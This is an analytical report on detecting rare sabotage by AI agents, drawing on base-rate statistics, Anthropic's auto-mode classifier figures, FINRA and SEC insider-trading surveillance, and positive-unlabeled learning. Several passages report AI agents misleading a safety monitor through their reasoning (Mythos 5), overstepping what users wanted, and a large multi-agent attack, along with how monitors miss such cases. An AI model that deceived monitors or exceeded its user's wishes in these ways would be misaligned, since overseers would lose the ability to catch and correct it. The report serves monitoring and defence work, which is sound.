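Developers usually test a detector on a collection with many planted cases of sabotage, since a random sample of real transcripts might contain none. This makes precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain sabotage, look far better than it will be in use. The National Research Council gives the example of a polygraph that catches half of the guilty. In a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail the test are guilty. In a group of employees, one in 1,000 of whom is a spy, only 0.4 percent of those who fail the same test are spies.

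A short formula converts one figure into the other. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

odds that an alert is true in deployment = odds that an alert is true in the test × (base-rate odds in deployment / base-rate odds in the test)

In the polygraph example, 81 percent corresponds to odds of about 4.3. The base-rate odds are 1 among the suspects and 1/999 among the employees, so the odds among the employees are 4.3/999, a probability of about 0.4 percent. The transcript detector would have a precision of 98.9 percent on a test set in which half the transcripts were sabotage, and the formula converts this to the 0.009 percent calculated above.

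The conversion assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test, which is often too optimistic. The planted cases may be more obvious than real ones, and the innocent records may be less varied than those in real use. Axelsson suspected that the innocent records lacked variety in the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors, because its organizers varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the ordinary traffic.

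Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of the first problem. It describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. These are different kinds of misbehavior, so the comparison is imperfect, but a developer who had only the artificial set would have underestimated the miss rate on the real actions by a factor of about three. Artificial cases can also be harder than real ones. Apollo Research later tested an improved version of the classifier with attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 7 percent of them, and Anthropic warned readers not to take that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

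### Screening in two stages

A developer can lower the false-positive rate by screening twice. A fast first stage screens every transcript, and a slower second stage screens only those the first flagged. Suppose each stage has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, which gives a recall of 81 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The week's 10 million transcripts then produce about eight true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Precision is 0.8 percent, roughly 90 times better than with one stage.

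Independence means that the second stage is no more likely to flag an innocent transcript that the first stage flagged than any other innocent transcript. This is rarely true. For example, both stages will probably flag a transcript in which an agent deletes files for good reasons. If the second stage passes 30 percent of the false alerts it receives instead of 1 percent, 30,000 of them remain. The developer therefore has to measure the second stage on the transcripts that the first stage flags. Dependence may also raise the combined recall slightly above 81 percent, because cases that are easy for the first stage to detect tend to be easy for the second.

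Anthropic's auto-mode classifier has two such stages, and Anthropic measured them together.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms but also increased the number of misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. Both stages read the same text and differ only in the final instruction, which tells the first stage to give a quick verdict and err toward blocking, and the second to reason carefully. A third stage of the same kind would probably clear a smaller share, because the remaining false alarms are the ones that still looked dangerous after careful reasoning.

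Stages are more likely to err independently if they use different evidence. The Anthropic monitor that Mythos 5 misled flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. The same reasoning might well have misled a second monitor. But hiding the reasoning would not always help. In the incident with the internal research model, the same monitor raised the alarm only because of what the model wrote about the harm it had caused.

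A developer who ran the two versions of the monitor in sequence and required both to flag a transcript would probably have missed both incidents. Raising an alert when either version flagged a transcript would have caught both, but it would also have combined their false alarms. Two-stage screening always involves this trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, because a case that either stage misses is lost.

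For that reason, a first stage should escalate transcripts liberally, as Anthropic's did in its scan of 481 million transcripts. It escalated about 1.9 percent of them, or 9.2 million. Only seven of those belonged to an incident, so the ratio improved from one in 69 million to roughly one in 1.3 million. A stage that passes 1.9 percent of what it reads can improve the odds by a factor of about 52 at most, even if it misses no incidents. For one in ten of the transcripts reaching human reviewers to belong to an incident, the second stage could have wrongly passed only 63 of the 9.2 million, or about 7 in a million.

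Treating these figures as the precision of a sabotage detector would be unfair. Anthropic called the search "an intentionally wide net", and the first stage was correct to flag any transcript that contained a web address. None of the four incidents was clearly sabotage, so the scan may have found no true cases under the strict definition.

### Actions, transcripts and models

The base rate also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose each of the 10 million transcripts contains 100 actions, each of the ten saboteurs takes one harmful action, and all ten are copies of the same model, one of the developer's 20.

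| Unit | Number in a week | True cases | Base rate | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| Transcript | 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 |
| Model, with all its runs | 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |

A false-positive rate means little without its unit, such as per action or per transcript. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent actions, and its errors are independent, 63 percent of innocent transcripts with 100 actions will contain at least one flag. To keep the rate per transcript at 8 in a million, the rate per action would have to be about 8 in 100 million. Errors actually cluster in certain transcripts, so the share of transcripts flagged is usually lower than this calculation suggests, but a long transcript still gives the detector many chances to raise a false flag.

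The auto-mode figures show the same effect. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per action, but at the software company Gusto about 10 percent of sessions include at least one blocked action. If errors were independent, 26 checked actions per session would be enough for false alarms alone to affect about 10 percent of sessions. Some of the blocks at Gusto were presumably justified.

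Counting flagged actions can also fail to reveal a harmful run. If a run is hundreds of actions long and a monitor flags 1 percent of them, the run is flagged several times. But a monitor with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag an innocent run of that length about as often. For this reason, Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably not have caught Mythos 5.

Axelsson described the choice of unit as an unsolved problem, because someone has to decide how much data a detector may examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion. In the network example, grouping the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each does not change the base rate, because each intrusion now affects one event. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that judges single records produces ten false alarms a day, while one that judges events produces one.

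Judging whole models looks best in the table, and it makes sense when many copies do the same thing. Some 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so even a monitor with poor recall would have had hundreds of chances to detect it, although if one copy escapes a monitor, near-identical copies may well escape for the same reason. But an alert about a model does not identify the harmful runs. Someone still has to find ten transcripts among perhaps 500,000, a base rate only 20 times higher than in the original problem.

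### When a long list of false alarms is worth reading

None of this proves that a detector with low precision is useless. Reviewing an alert pays if

precision × harm prevented per true case > cost of reviewing one alert

The harm from a false alarm varies greatly between fields. The National Research Council reports that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and that the officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. A false alarm about a transcript usually takes only the time needed to read it. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and tries another way, which is why Anthropic calls such errors "survivable". The council thought it reasonable to use a threshold that flags cases readily where false alarms do little harm.

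The next table makes this comparison for the ten saboteurs, nine of whom the detector catches. It uses assumed costs per alert of $10 for a quick human check and $300 for a thorough investigation. The $300 is close to what the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent on computing per transcript analyzed.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 8 in a million |
|---|---|---|
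| Alerts | about 100,000 | 90 |
| Quick check, cost per true case | $111,000 | $100 |
| Thorough investigation, cost per true case | $3.3 million | $3,000 |

If each act of sabotage would cost the company $10 million, even the long list is worth investigating thoroughly. At $100,000 each, the long list is not worth even a quick check, but the short list is still clearly worth reviewing. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every true case in time to prevent the harm. If an agent has already leaked a secret, much of the damage is done before anyone reads the transcript.

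Staff time is the tighter limit. At ten minutes each, 100,000 alerts would occupy more than 400 people full time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50 transcripts a week reach the company's researchers for manual review. A developer that can review so few would do better to rank transcripts by how suspicious they look and read from the top. If five true cases were among the first 50, a reviewer would find one in every ten transcripts, even though only 0.009 percent of the full list were true cases. Reviewers should stop when the next transcript is too unlikely to be a true case to justify the time needed to read it. Ranking helps only if sabotage looks more suspicious than honest work, and transcripts from an agent that hides its actions well will be far down the list.

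Reviewers can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes a detector pointless. For agents, a developer might wait for a second alert about the same run before acting. Two independent alerts, each multiplying the odds by 90, would raise a chance of one in a million to about 0.8 percent, the same gain as from two independent stages.

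According to the National Research Council, doctors screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests when the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or when a better follow-up test exists, and the polygraph had no such follow-up. Investigators of AI agents are better placed because they can question the model and re-run it with altered evidence. This costs hundreds of dollars per transcript, so it is much easier to do for the 90 alerts on the short list than for the 100,000 on the long one.

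## How do FINRA and the SEC find insider trading?

Every day, according to Braine, FINRA staff look for announcements that significantly moved the price of a company's securities, then examine who traded beforehand. They cover all US trading in stocks, options and bonds. Investigators had no reason to single out any purchase of TravelCenters stock until BP announced that it would buy the company. They then knew which stock to examine, which weeks mattered and which trades had made money. Looking only at those weeks raises the base rate of insider trading among the trades they examine, because anyone who wants to profit from inside information about a deal has to trade before it becomes public.

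### From an announcement to a referral

The most detailed public account of how investigators find insider trading is GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1988), a report by the investigative agency of the US Congress. It describes surveillance at the New York Stock Exchange, two other exchanges and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). At most of them, computers raised an alert when a stock's price or volume moved outside its usual range, which the New York exchange calculated from the previous 30 days. Analysts then looked for an innocent explanation, such as news the company had already published, a newspaper column recommending the stock, or a discovery by one company that had lifted its whole industry. The Chicago Board Options Exchange instead started from major news and checked the trading that came before it, as FINRA does now.

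When analysts could not explain the trading, investigators collected two lists of names. Brokers supplied the names of customers who had traded during the suspicious period. The company, or both companies in a merger, supplied a chronology of who had learned of the deal and when. Investigators looked for names that appeared on both lists, and then for weaker links, such as a trader who lived near a director or belonged to the same club. The dates in a chronology also help to rule people out. If a lawyer first learned of a deal on March 10, the lawyer can't have tipped off a friend who bought shares on March 1.

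FINRA still works in much this way, with better tools. FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024) describes a team of about 65 people who investigate insider trading and front running (trading ahead of a customer's order). For a single announcement, they may have to narrow millions of trades down to the most suspicious accounts. They use social media and data on where people live to connect those accounts to someone who knew about the deal. FINRA also sends company insiders a list of suspicious traders and asks which names they recognize. If the trading still looks suspicious, the team writes a referral of 10 to 30 pages that covers the traders' backgrounds, trading patterns and possible sources.

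In 2024, FINRA said that an investigation took six to eight months. FINRA (2026) reports that investigations now take less than half that time, and many take only days or weeks, because analysts have new tools, some of which use generative AI. FINRA also requests fewer "blue sheets", detailed records of customers' trades that brokers can take up to two weeks to compile. FINRA's *Streamlining Data Requests While Enhancing Oversight* reports that these requests fell from 273,000 in 2022 to about 80,000 in 2025. That is a drop from about 169 requests per referral of any kind to about 46. The drop doesn't show that FINRA has become more accurate, because FINRA now gets much of the same information from data it already holds.

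FINRA passes most cases on because it can discipline only brokerage firms and the people who work for them. It could not discipline Tyler Loudon, who was just an investor. The SEC can demand telephone and bank records from anyone in the United States. According to a 2007 GAO report, SEC staff respond to a referral by opening an inquiry of up to 60 days, then decide whether to investigate fully. If the evidence is strong enough, the SEC can file a civil complaint in federal court or bring an administrative proceeding, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

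A search that starts from one company's news can miss trades in other companies. Matthew Panuwat, an executive who knew that his company was about to be acquired, bought options in a comparable company and made more than $100,000 when that company's stock rose. The SEC charged him, and a court accepted its argument that news about one company can be material to another. Such a search can also miss a person who makes small trades before many different announcements. According to GAO, an SEC commissioner told Congress in 1987 that investigators often missed patterns across several stocks because they typically examined one stock at a time.

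### Starting from the trader

The SEC set out to fix this in 2010 by creating a Market Abuse Unit. Arnold & Porter's *The SEC's "Trader-Based" Approach to Insider Trading Enforcement* (2016) explains how the unit reversed the usual order of work. Its staff first search years of trading records for people whose trades were repeatedly well timed, or for groups of people who kept making the same trades. They then ask what source of information those people might share.

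Investigators can do much of this work in secret. When an investigation starts from the news, they often contact traders quickly to get their explanations on record, which also warns anyone who traded with them. When it starts from a trader, they may not contact anyone until shortly before they bring charges.

The unit's main tool is ARTEMIS, the Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations*, ARTEMIS combines about 10 billion records of stock and options trades and ranks trades by undisclosed measures. The SEC has said only that it looks for patterns such as "improbably successful trading across different securities over time".

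A calculation shows why repeated purchases before takeovers are informative. Suppose there are a million innocent accounts and 200 takeovers, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of buying the target's stock shortly before any one takeover. If these purchases are independent, chance alone produces the following numbers.

| Well-timed purchases | Innocent accounts with at least that many |
|---|---|
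| 1 | about 181,000 |
| 3 | about 1,100 |
| 5 | about 2 |
| 10 | practically none |

One well-timed purchase is almost no evidence of insider trading, but five would justify an investigation. However, some professionals specialize in guessing which companies will be taken over, and they will make many well-timed purchases without any inside information. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises such clients, warned them that innocent trading might come under more scrutiny. Investigators can therefore use the number of well-timed trades to rank people for review, but they still have to find the source of any inside information.

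The source was easy to guess in the case of Gary Pusey, a plumber. Pusey traded ahead of at least ten deals in 2014 and 2015, and the bank Barclays had advised a company involved in each one. His close friend Steven McClatchey was a director there. Pusey pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors, and McClatchey later admitted giving him tips for money.

Fortune's *Here's How the SEC Is Using Big Data to Catch Insider Trading* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that nine cases had begun with this kind of analysis, about 7 percent of the insider-trading cases the SEC had brought since 2014. That implies a total of roughly 130 cases, most of which began with a FINRA referral or a tip. No newer count appears to be public. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Developments in SEC and FINRA Enforcement and Exams for Investment Advisers* (2025) credits the SEC's data analysis with "numerous" cases, including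 insider trading, but gives no figure.

Even a perfect version of ARTEMIS would probably have missed Loudon, because his known offense was a single purchase before one deal. FINRA found him because it was examining that deal. The two kinds of search catch different people, so neither can replace the other.

Reviewing trades around a single announcement and searching by trader both have trouble with people who spread their trades across many events and accounts. FINRA's *Fraud Stoppers* (2022) describes Jose Luis Casero Sanchez, a compliance analyst at an investment bank whose job was to stop colleagues from misusing confidential information. The SEC charged him with trading on at least 45 events involving the bank's clients. He had used accounts in his parents' names and kept each trade small, making only about $10,000 per event. Each trade would have ranked low in a review of a single announcement,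 and a search by trader would have had to link the accounts first. Investigators still caught him, but FINRA does not explain which clue led them to him.

### Tips and shared credit

Many insider-trading cases begin when someone gives investigators information. GAO traced the leads for 45 SEC insider-trading cases from fiscal years 1985 and 1986. Ten of those cases had two sources.

| Source of the lead | Cases |
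|---|---|
| Exchanges and NASD | 24 |
| Informants | 15 |
| Other SEC staff or government agencies | 12 |
| News media | 4 |

Investigators needed two of these sources in the best-known case of that period. The New York Stock Exchange had noticed many suspicious trades through a foreign bank, but foreign secrecy laws often kept US investigators from learning who was behind such trades. The SEC opened its investigation only after a brokerage firm forwarded an anonymous tip. The investigation led to Dennis Levine, who gave up $11.6 million in profits, and then to Ivan Boesky, a much wealthier trader.

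It is often unclear which method found a case. Fortune reported that the SEC's data analysts were credited with the case against the banker Sean Stewart, but FINRA says its inquiry into trades by Stewart's father triggered the SEC and FBI investigations. Both may be true, since the SEC could have used its data to extend a case that FINRA had started. Counts such as Reuters' nine cases therefore depend on who decides where a case began. Any estimate of a detector's recall based on the cases credited to it would have the same problem.

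### Proving what a trader knew

A well-timed trade doesn't prove that the buyer had inside information. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, people generally trade "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade. Investigators therefore have to prove that the buyer had the information, but not that it caused the purchase. SEC officials told GAO that there are usually no independent eyewitnesses, so they have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

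One of GAO's examples shows how they do this. Joseph Gaffney, a vice president of Coplay Cement, knew that the company was discussing a merger with Louisville Cement. In August 1984, Gaffney called his friend James Moran, who then bought 400 shares of Louisville Cement for about $15,000. Gaffney sent Moran a check for $15,000. In September, the two spoke for 20 minutes the day after a negotiating session. On October 22, when the talks were going badly, Moran spoke nine times with another friend, Guy Speciale, and both sold shares. Eight days later, the companies announced the merger at $72 a share, nearly twice what Moran had paid. Moran and Speciale made about $139,000 between them.

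Friends lend each other money and call each other, so none of these facts would prove much alone, but together they are hard to explain unless Moran and Speciale knew how the talks were going. The sales are especially strong evidence because the public could not have known that the talks were in trouble. An investigator who looked only for purchases before good news would have missed these sales.

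The case against Fei Yan includes more direct evidence. The SEC accused Yan, whose wife was a lawyer at a corporate law firm, of trading ahead of two deals that she and her firm were working on. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC alleged that he had searched the internet for "how sec detect unusual trade" before one of these trades. He had also read about earlier insider-trading cases and used a brokerage account in another name.

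The search suggests that Yan expected the SEC to object to the trade, which makes an innocent mistake unlikely. It does not show that he had learned anything from his wife, because a nervous investor who had bought on a hunch might conceivably search for the same thing. The SEC's evidence linking him to the deals was that the same law firm had advised on both. The SEC first noticed Yan because data analysis flagged his trade as suspicious, and it then used the search as evidence of his state of mind.

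Asking questions sometimes produces the best evidence, as it did with Loudon. Usama Malik, the finance chief of the drug company Immunomedics, received one of FINRA's lists of suspicious traders. It included his girlfriend, Lauren Wood, who lived with him and had bought shares before good news about a cancer drug. According to FINRA, Malik did not identify her as his girlfriend and falsely claimed that they had not been in contact. He could have failed to mention the relationship by innocent mistake, but an innocent person would be unlikely to deny being in contact with someone they lived with.

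Asking questions can also fail at first. When Stewart's bank confronted him about FINRA's inquiry, he said that his father had chosen the stock independently. Stewart then passed on information about three more deals, and a friend of his father's made the trades. The friend later became a government witness and secretly recorded the father describing how Stewart had complained about an unused tip: "I handed you this on a silver platter and you didn't invest." The SEC's covert method avoids alerting people like Stewart, but investigators lose the confessions and lies that questions can produce early.

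In a civil case, the SEC must show that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Many civil cases end in a settlement. Gaffney and his friends, for example, gave up their profits and paid penalties without admitting or denying the allegations. The public record of insider trading therefore mixes convictions with settlements and untested charges, and anyone who uses it as a set of confirmed positives has to decide which of these to include.

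### How many alerts lead to a charge?

Published figures on the whole process are rare and old. The best are in the two GAO reports, which cover referrals from the exchanges as well as from NASD.

| Insider-trading matters | 1985–86 | Fiscal years 2003–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts or news events reviewed | 83,223 | Not published |
| Referrals to the SEC | 468 | 1,296 |
| SEC inquiries opened | 208 | 559 |
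| Full investigations | Not given separately | 334 |
| Enforcement actions | Not given for these referrals | 34 |

In 1985–86, analysts made one referral for about every 178 alerts or news events they reviewed. GAO cautioned that the four organizations' figures were not necessarily comparable, partly because the Chicago exchange counted news events and the others counted unusual trading. In those two years, the SEC brought 24 cases that involved leads from exchanges or NASD, or about one for every 3,500 reviews. That ratio is approximate because some of those cases must have begun with reviews in earlier years.

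The SEC opened an inquiry for about 44 percent of referrals in the 1980s and 43 percent two decades later. For 2003–06, the true rate of enforcement was probably somewhere between one action for every 38 referrals and one for about every four. The lower rate comes from data GAO collected in April 2007, when 385 of the 574 investigations that had come from referrals of all kinds were still open. Insider-trading investigations took about 18 months on average. The higher rate assumes that all 334 insider-trading investigations eventually led to an action.

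Researchers can't assume that the traders were innocent in every case the SEC dropped, because it dropped some for reasons other than weak evidence. Of the 253 referrals it declined in 1985–86, it declined 48 solely because the traders had made little or no profit, and five because the referral was too old. It declined another 188 for a combination of reasons, which could include a failure to connect the traders to an insider. In 2003–06, it closed 4 percent of its inquiries into all kinds of misconduct because it lacked the resources to continue.

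The recent figures are much less complete. FINRA publishes a yearly count of its market-abuse referrals, which include manipulation and other fraud. It made 1,935 in 2023, and the 450 or more insider-trading referrals that year were about 23 percent of these. The total fell to 1,369 in 2024. For 2025, FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives 1,729 referrals for potential fraud, insider trading or other misconduct. FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day that year.

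FINRA does not appear to have published a separate insider-trading figure for 2024, 2025 or 2026, and its home page still shows the 2023 figure. If insider trading had stayed at 23 percent of referrals, FINRA would have made about 320 such referrals in 2024 and 400 in 2025. But the share may well have changed, since insider trading made up 79 percent of the referrals GAO counted in 2003–06.

There is also no recent public figure for the number of alerts behind each referral, or for the share of referrals that lead to charges. FINRA says that its referrals "routinely result in criminal and civil action", which could mean a tenth of them or half. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the precision of today's surveillance. Its recall is even harder to establish, because that requires estimating how many insider trades nobody noticed.

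### Better records and trained models

For most of its history, the SEC had no complete record of trading to search. ARTEMIS initially relied on blue sheets that the SEC had gathered during earlier investigations. These contained billions of records, but none for people who had traded only in stocks that nobody had investigated.

The Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of US trading in stocks and options, was meant to close this gap. The SEC's 2016 plan called for it to store every order, execution and cancellation. FINRA says the audit trail improves on its earlier data because it follows each order from beginning to end, covers trading in many securities at once, and arrives nearly in real time. Investigators also no longer have to choose a limited period before they request records, so they can look further back when a suspicious account turns up. FINRA now runs its automated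 searches on this data, including those for insider trading, though the data still can't show what a buyer was told privately.

Records of orders reveal more about market manipulation than about insider trading, and FINRA's use of machine learning is most advanced in detecting manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. FINRA used to search for such conduct with rules that each flagged any trading that met a list of conditions. According to its *Deep Learning* (2022), FINRA redesigned 11 of these searches as eight deep learning models, which are large neural networks that learn from examples.

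FINRA's data scientists began by turning market data into charts. They reasoned that if an expert could see from a chart why some trading was suspicious, an image-recognition network could learn to recognize it too. They needed many labeled examples. They had plenty for some kinds of manipulation, but for others they had to search for more or construct artificial ones. C.K. Chow, who led the work, called the scarcity of labels a limiting factor and admitted that the first version of every model was imperfect.

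The models were also harder to check than the rules, because a neural network contains no written rule that a programmer can compare with the code. FINRA's quality-assurance staff and internal auditors helped develop a process for testing each model before release and monitoring it afterward. The team had trained the first models on older data, and had to adjust them after moving to the audit trail because they gave different results on the new records.

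Analysts review everything the models flag. They discuss the results with the data scientists and decide which examples to add or remove before retraining. FINRA said it did not expect ever to automate this step. Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but not the cases a model has missed. Brokerage firms, exchanges and other regulators partly make up for this by sending FINRA suspicious examples, which it can add to the training data. FINRA's account gives no recall, precision or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new models are than the rules they replaced.

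This success may not carry over to insider trading. An expert can often recognize spoofing from the orders alone, but can't identify a purchase like Loudon's as insider trading that way. FINRA says its insider-trading tools also use deep learning, along with software that maps where people live and how they are connected, but it has not described how it trained those tools. Academic researchers have trained and tested models on insider trades more openly, with mixed results.

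### Trading that nobody monitored

A model can't detect misconduct in records it never receives. Banks must also monitor their own trading, and in March 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million for doing this inadequately. The Comptroller's office found that the bank had not monitored billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. An unmonitored venue raises no alerts, so in a count of alerts it looks the same as a venue with no misconduct. Anthropic's first search for incidents similarly missed a whole set of transcripts.

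Exchanges have missed violations even when they had the records. GAO summarizes several cases that the SEC brought against exchanges in 2006 and 2007, mostly over rules that protect customers' orders. The Boston Stock Exchange missed hundreds and perhaps thousands of violations a day between 1999 and 2004. Internal documents showed that people at every level knew its surveillance system was flawed and produced too many alerts to be useful. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange's reports on front running contained too many false alarms to be effective. Some of its other reports used the wrong limits and excluded trades that might have been violations.

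## How can a detector learn from confirmed cases and unlabeled records?

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from confirmed positives and unlabeled records, without any confirmed negatives. Biologists use it to extend databases that list proteins with a certain function but don't list proteins that lack it. AI developers similarly have confirmed cases of sabotage and unlabeled records, but no records confirmed to be free of sabotage.

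A simple shortcut is to treat every unlabeled record as innocent and train an ordinary classifier to separate these records from the confirmed cases. Precision and recall estimates made under this assumption are badly wrong, but the shortcut does less harm when the detector is used only to rank records. The reason for this difference, and the conditions under which the shortcut fails, follow from the mathematics of PU learning.

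### Labels and true classes

PU learning describes each record with two variables. The true class *y* is 1 for a true case and 0 for an innocent record. The label *s* is 1 if investigators have confirmed the record as a case, and 0 otherwise. A record with *s* = 1 therefore has *y* = 1, but a record with *s* = 0 can have either class.

PU learning calls the base rate the class prior, π. The label frequency, *c*, is the probability that a true case has a label. If a developer has a million transcripts, 200 of which contain sabotage, and investigators have confirmed 20 of those, then π is 0.0002 and *c* is 0.1.

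| | Labeled | Unlabeled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Innocent records | 0 | 999,800 | 999,800 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Here π is 0.0002 and *c* is 0.1. The developer would not know either number. It could count only the share of records with labels, 20 in a million, which equals π times *c*. If it learned one number, it could calculate the other.

This works only if the labeled and unlabeled records come from one set that investigators have partly labeled. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) contrasts this with the case-control scenario, in which someone collects the positives separately. That scenario would apply if a developer took its positives from staged experiments, like those of Lynch and colleagues, and its unlabeled records from its own agents' daily work. The number of positives would then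 depend on how many experiments the researchers had run, and would not indicate how much real sabotage had gone unnoticed.

### From scores to probabilities

The central result of positive-unlabeled (PU) learning comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). It assumes that every true case is equally likely to be labeled, whatever it looks like, a condition called "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Confirmed cases of sabotage probably violate this assumption, because investigators tend to find the obvious ones first.

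Let *x* stand for everything the classifier can read in a record. The probability that a record with content *x* has a label is

p(*s* = 1 | *x*) = p(*y* = 1 and *s* = 1 | *x*), because only true cases have labels

= p(*y* = 1 | *x*) · p(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*), by the definition of conditional probability

= *c* · p(*y* = 1 | *x*), because under SCAR the chance of a label does not depend on *x*.

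An ordinary classifier trained to tell labeled records from unlabeled ones estimates the left side. The developer can then divide the classifier's score by *c* to get p(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that the record is a true case.

In the example, the probability that a transcript with a score of 0.04 is a true case is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. Out of 100 transcripts with that score, 40 would be true cases, and four of those would be labeled. The chance that one of the 96 unlabeled transcripts contains sabotage is 36/96, or 37.5 percent, slightly below 40 percent because the labeled cases are excluded. No score should exceed 0.1, since even an unmistakable case has only a one in ten chance of being labeled. A developer who wants to flag every transcript that is more likely than not to be sabotage would therefore set the threshold at 0.05 instead of 0.5.

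The division gives correct answers only if the scores are already accurate probabilities. Logistic regression usually produces such scores, according to Elkan and Noto, but several other common methods need an extra step to convert their scores into probabilities.

To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto set aside some of the labeled cases before training and averaged the classifier's scores on them. If each of these cases is unmistakable, its probability of being a true case is 1, so its score should equal *c*. They tested this on artificial data with 500 positives, a fifth of them labeled, and 1,000 negatives. The average score of just 20 held-out cases was 0.193, close to the correct value of 0.2.

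The estimate is much worse when true cases resemble innocent records. Suppose the 200 acts of sabotage look, from their content, only 40 percent likely on average to be sabotage. The held-out cases would then have an average score of 0.04 instead of 0.1. The developer would conclude that its 20 labeled cases were 4 percent of 500 acts of sabotage, rather than 10 percent of 200, and would treat the transcript with a score of 0.04 as certain sabotage.

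The same formula can also improve training. An unlabeled transcript with a score of 0.04 enters the training data twice, once as a case with a weight of 0.375 and once as an innocent record with a weight of 0.625. Elkan and Noto tried both uses of the formula on 2,453 proteins from a specialized database and 4,906 unlabeled ones. Biologists had found that 348 of the unlabeled proteins also belonged in the database. Both uses did better than the best earlier method. However, about 7 percent of the unlabeled proteins were hidden positives, far higher than the share of sabotage anyone would expect in a developer's transcripts.

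### Counting errors without innocent records

A second approach changes what the classifier tries to minimize during training. Normally, a training program adds up penalties for missed cases and for false alarms, but counting false alarms requires records that are known to be innocent. Du Plessis and colleagues found a way to estimate the total from positives and unlabeled records alone. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, write their formula as

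estimated risk = π · R⁺(confirmed) − π · R⁻(confirmed) + R⁻(unlabeled)

The risk is the average penalty per record. For a group of records, R⁺ is the average penalty when every record is counted as a case, and R⁻ is the average penalty when every record is counted as innocent. In the simplest version, each error has a penalty of one point, so R⁺ is the share of the group that the detector fails to flag and R⁻ is the share that it flags.

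Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of the million transcripts, including 16 of the 20 confirmed cases. The unlabeled term should cover a random sample of all records, so here it covers all one million transcripts.

| Term | What it estimates | Errors per million records |
|---|---|---|
| π · R⁺(confirmed) | Missed cases, from the 20 percent of confirmed cases that the detector misses | 40 |
| R⁻(unlabeled) | False alarms, if every flagged record were innocent | 1,000 |
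| − π · R⁻(confirmed) | True cases among the flagged records, from the 80 percent of confirmed cases that it flags | −160 |
| Estimated risk | | 880 |

If the confirmed cases are typical, the detector actually makes 880 errors: 40 missed cases and 840 false alarms. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any fixed detector. But computing it requires a value for π, and it becomes unreliable once a training program adjusts the detector to make the estimate smaller.

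A flexible model, such as a large neural network, can memorize the 20 confirmed cases and flag nothing else. The first term is then zero, the unlabeled term is 20 per million, and the formula subtracts all 200 true cases, as if the detector caught every one. The estimated risk is −180 errors per million, which is impossible, while the detector actually misses 180 cases. Training normally uses a smooth penalty that increases with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. With some of these penalties, the estimate has no lower limit, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the model flags the memorized cases more confidently.

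Kiryo and colleagues repaired this by noting that the last two terms together estimate the cost of false alarms, which can't be negative. They replaced the formula with

estimated risk = π · R⁺(confirmed) + max{0, R⁻(unlabeled) − π · R⁻(confirmed)}

In the example, the new estimate is zero instead of −180. This is still too low, but further memorization can no longer lower it. During training, the program processes the records in small batches. If the difference inside the brackets is negative for a batch, the program adjusts the model in the opposite direction, which partly undoes the memorization.

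They illustrated the problem by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased formula, the estimated risk on the training data fell below zero while the real risk on new digits rose. With the non-negative version, the network ended with a lower risk on new digits than an ordinary network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. About half of the digits were even, so this result shows little about targets as rare as sabotage.

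Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, found that the non-negative version still performed substantially worse than training on true labels. They proposed removing the likely hidden cases from the training data. On each pass through the data, their program ranks the unlabeled records by score, drops the top fraction π, and treats the rest as innocent. In the example, it would drop about 200 transcripts each time. On one image test, this method reached 82.3 percent accuracy, compared with 77.2 percent for the non-negative version, with π known in both cases.

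### How many cases are hidden?

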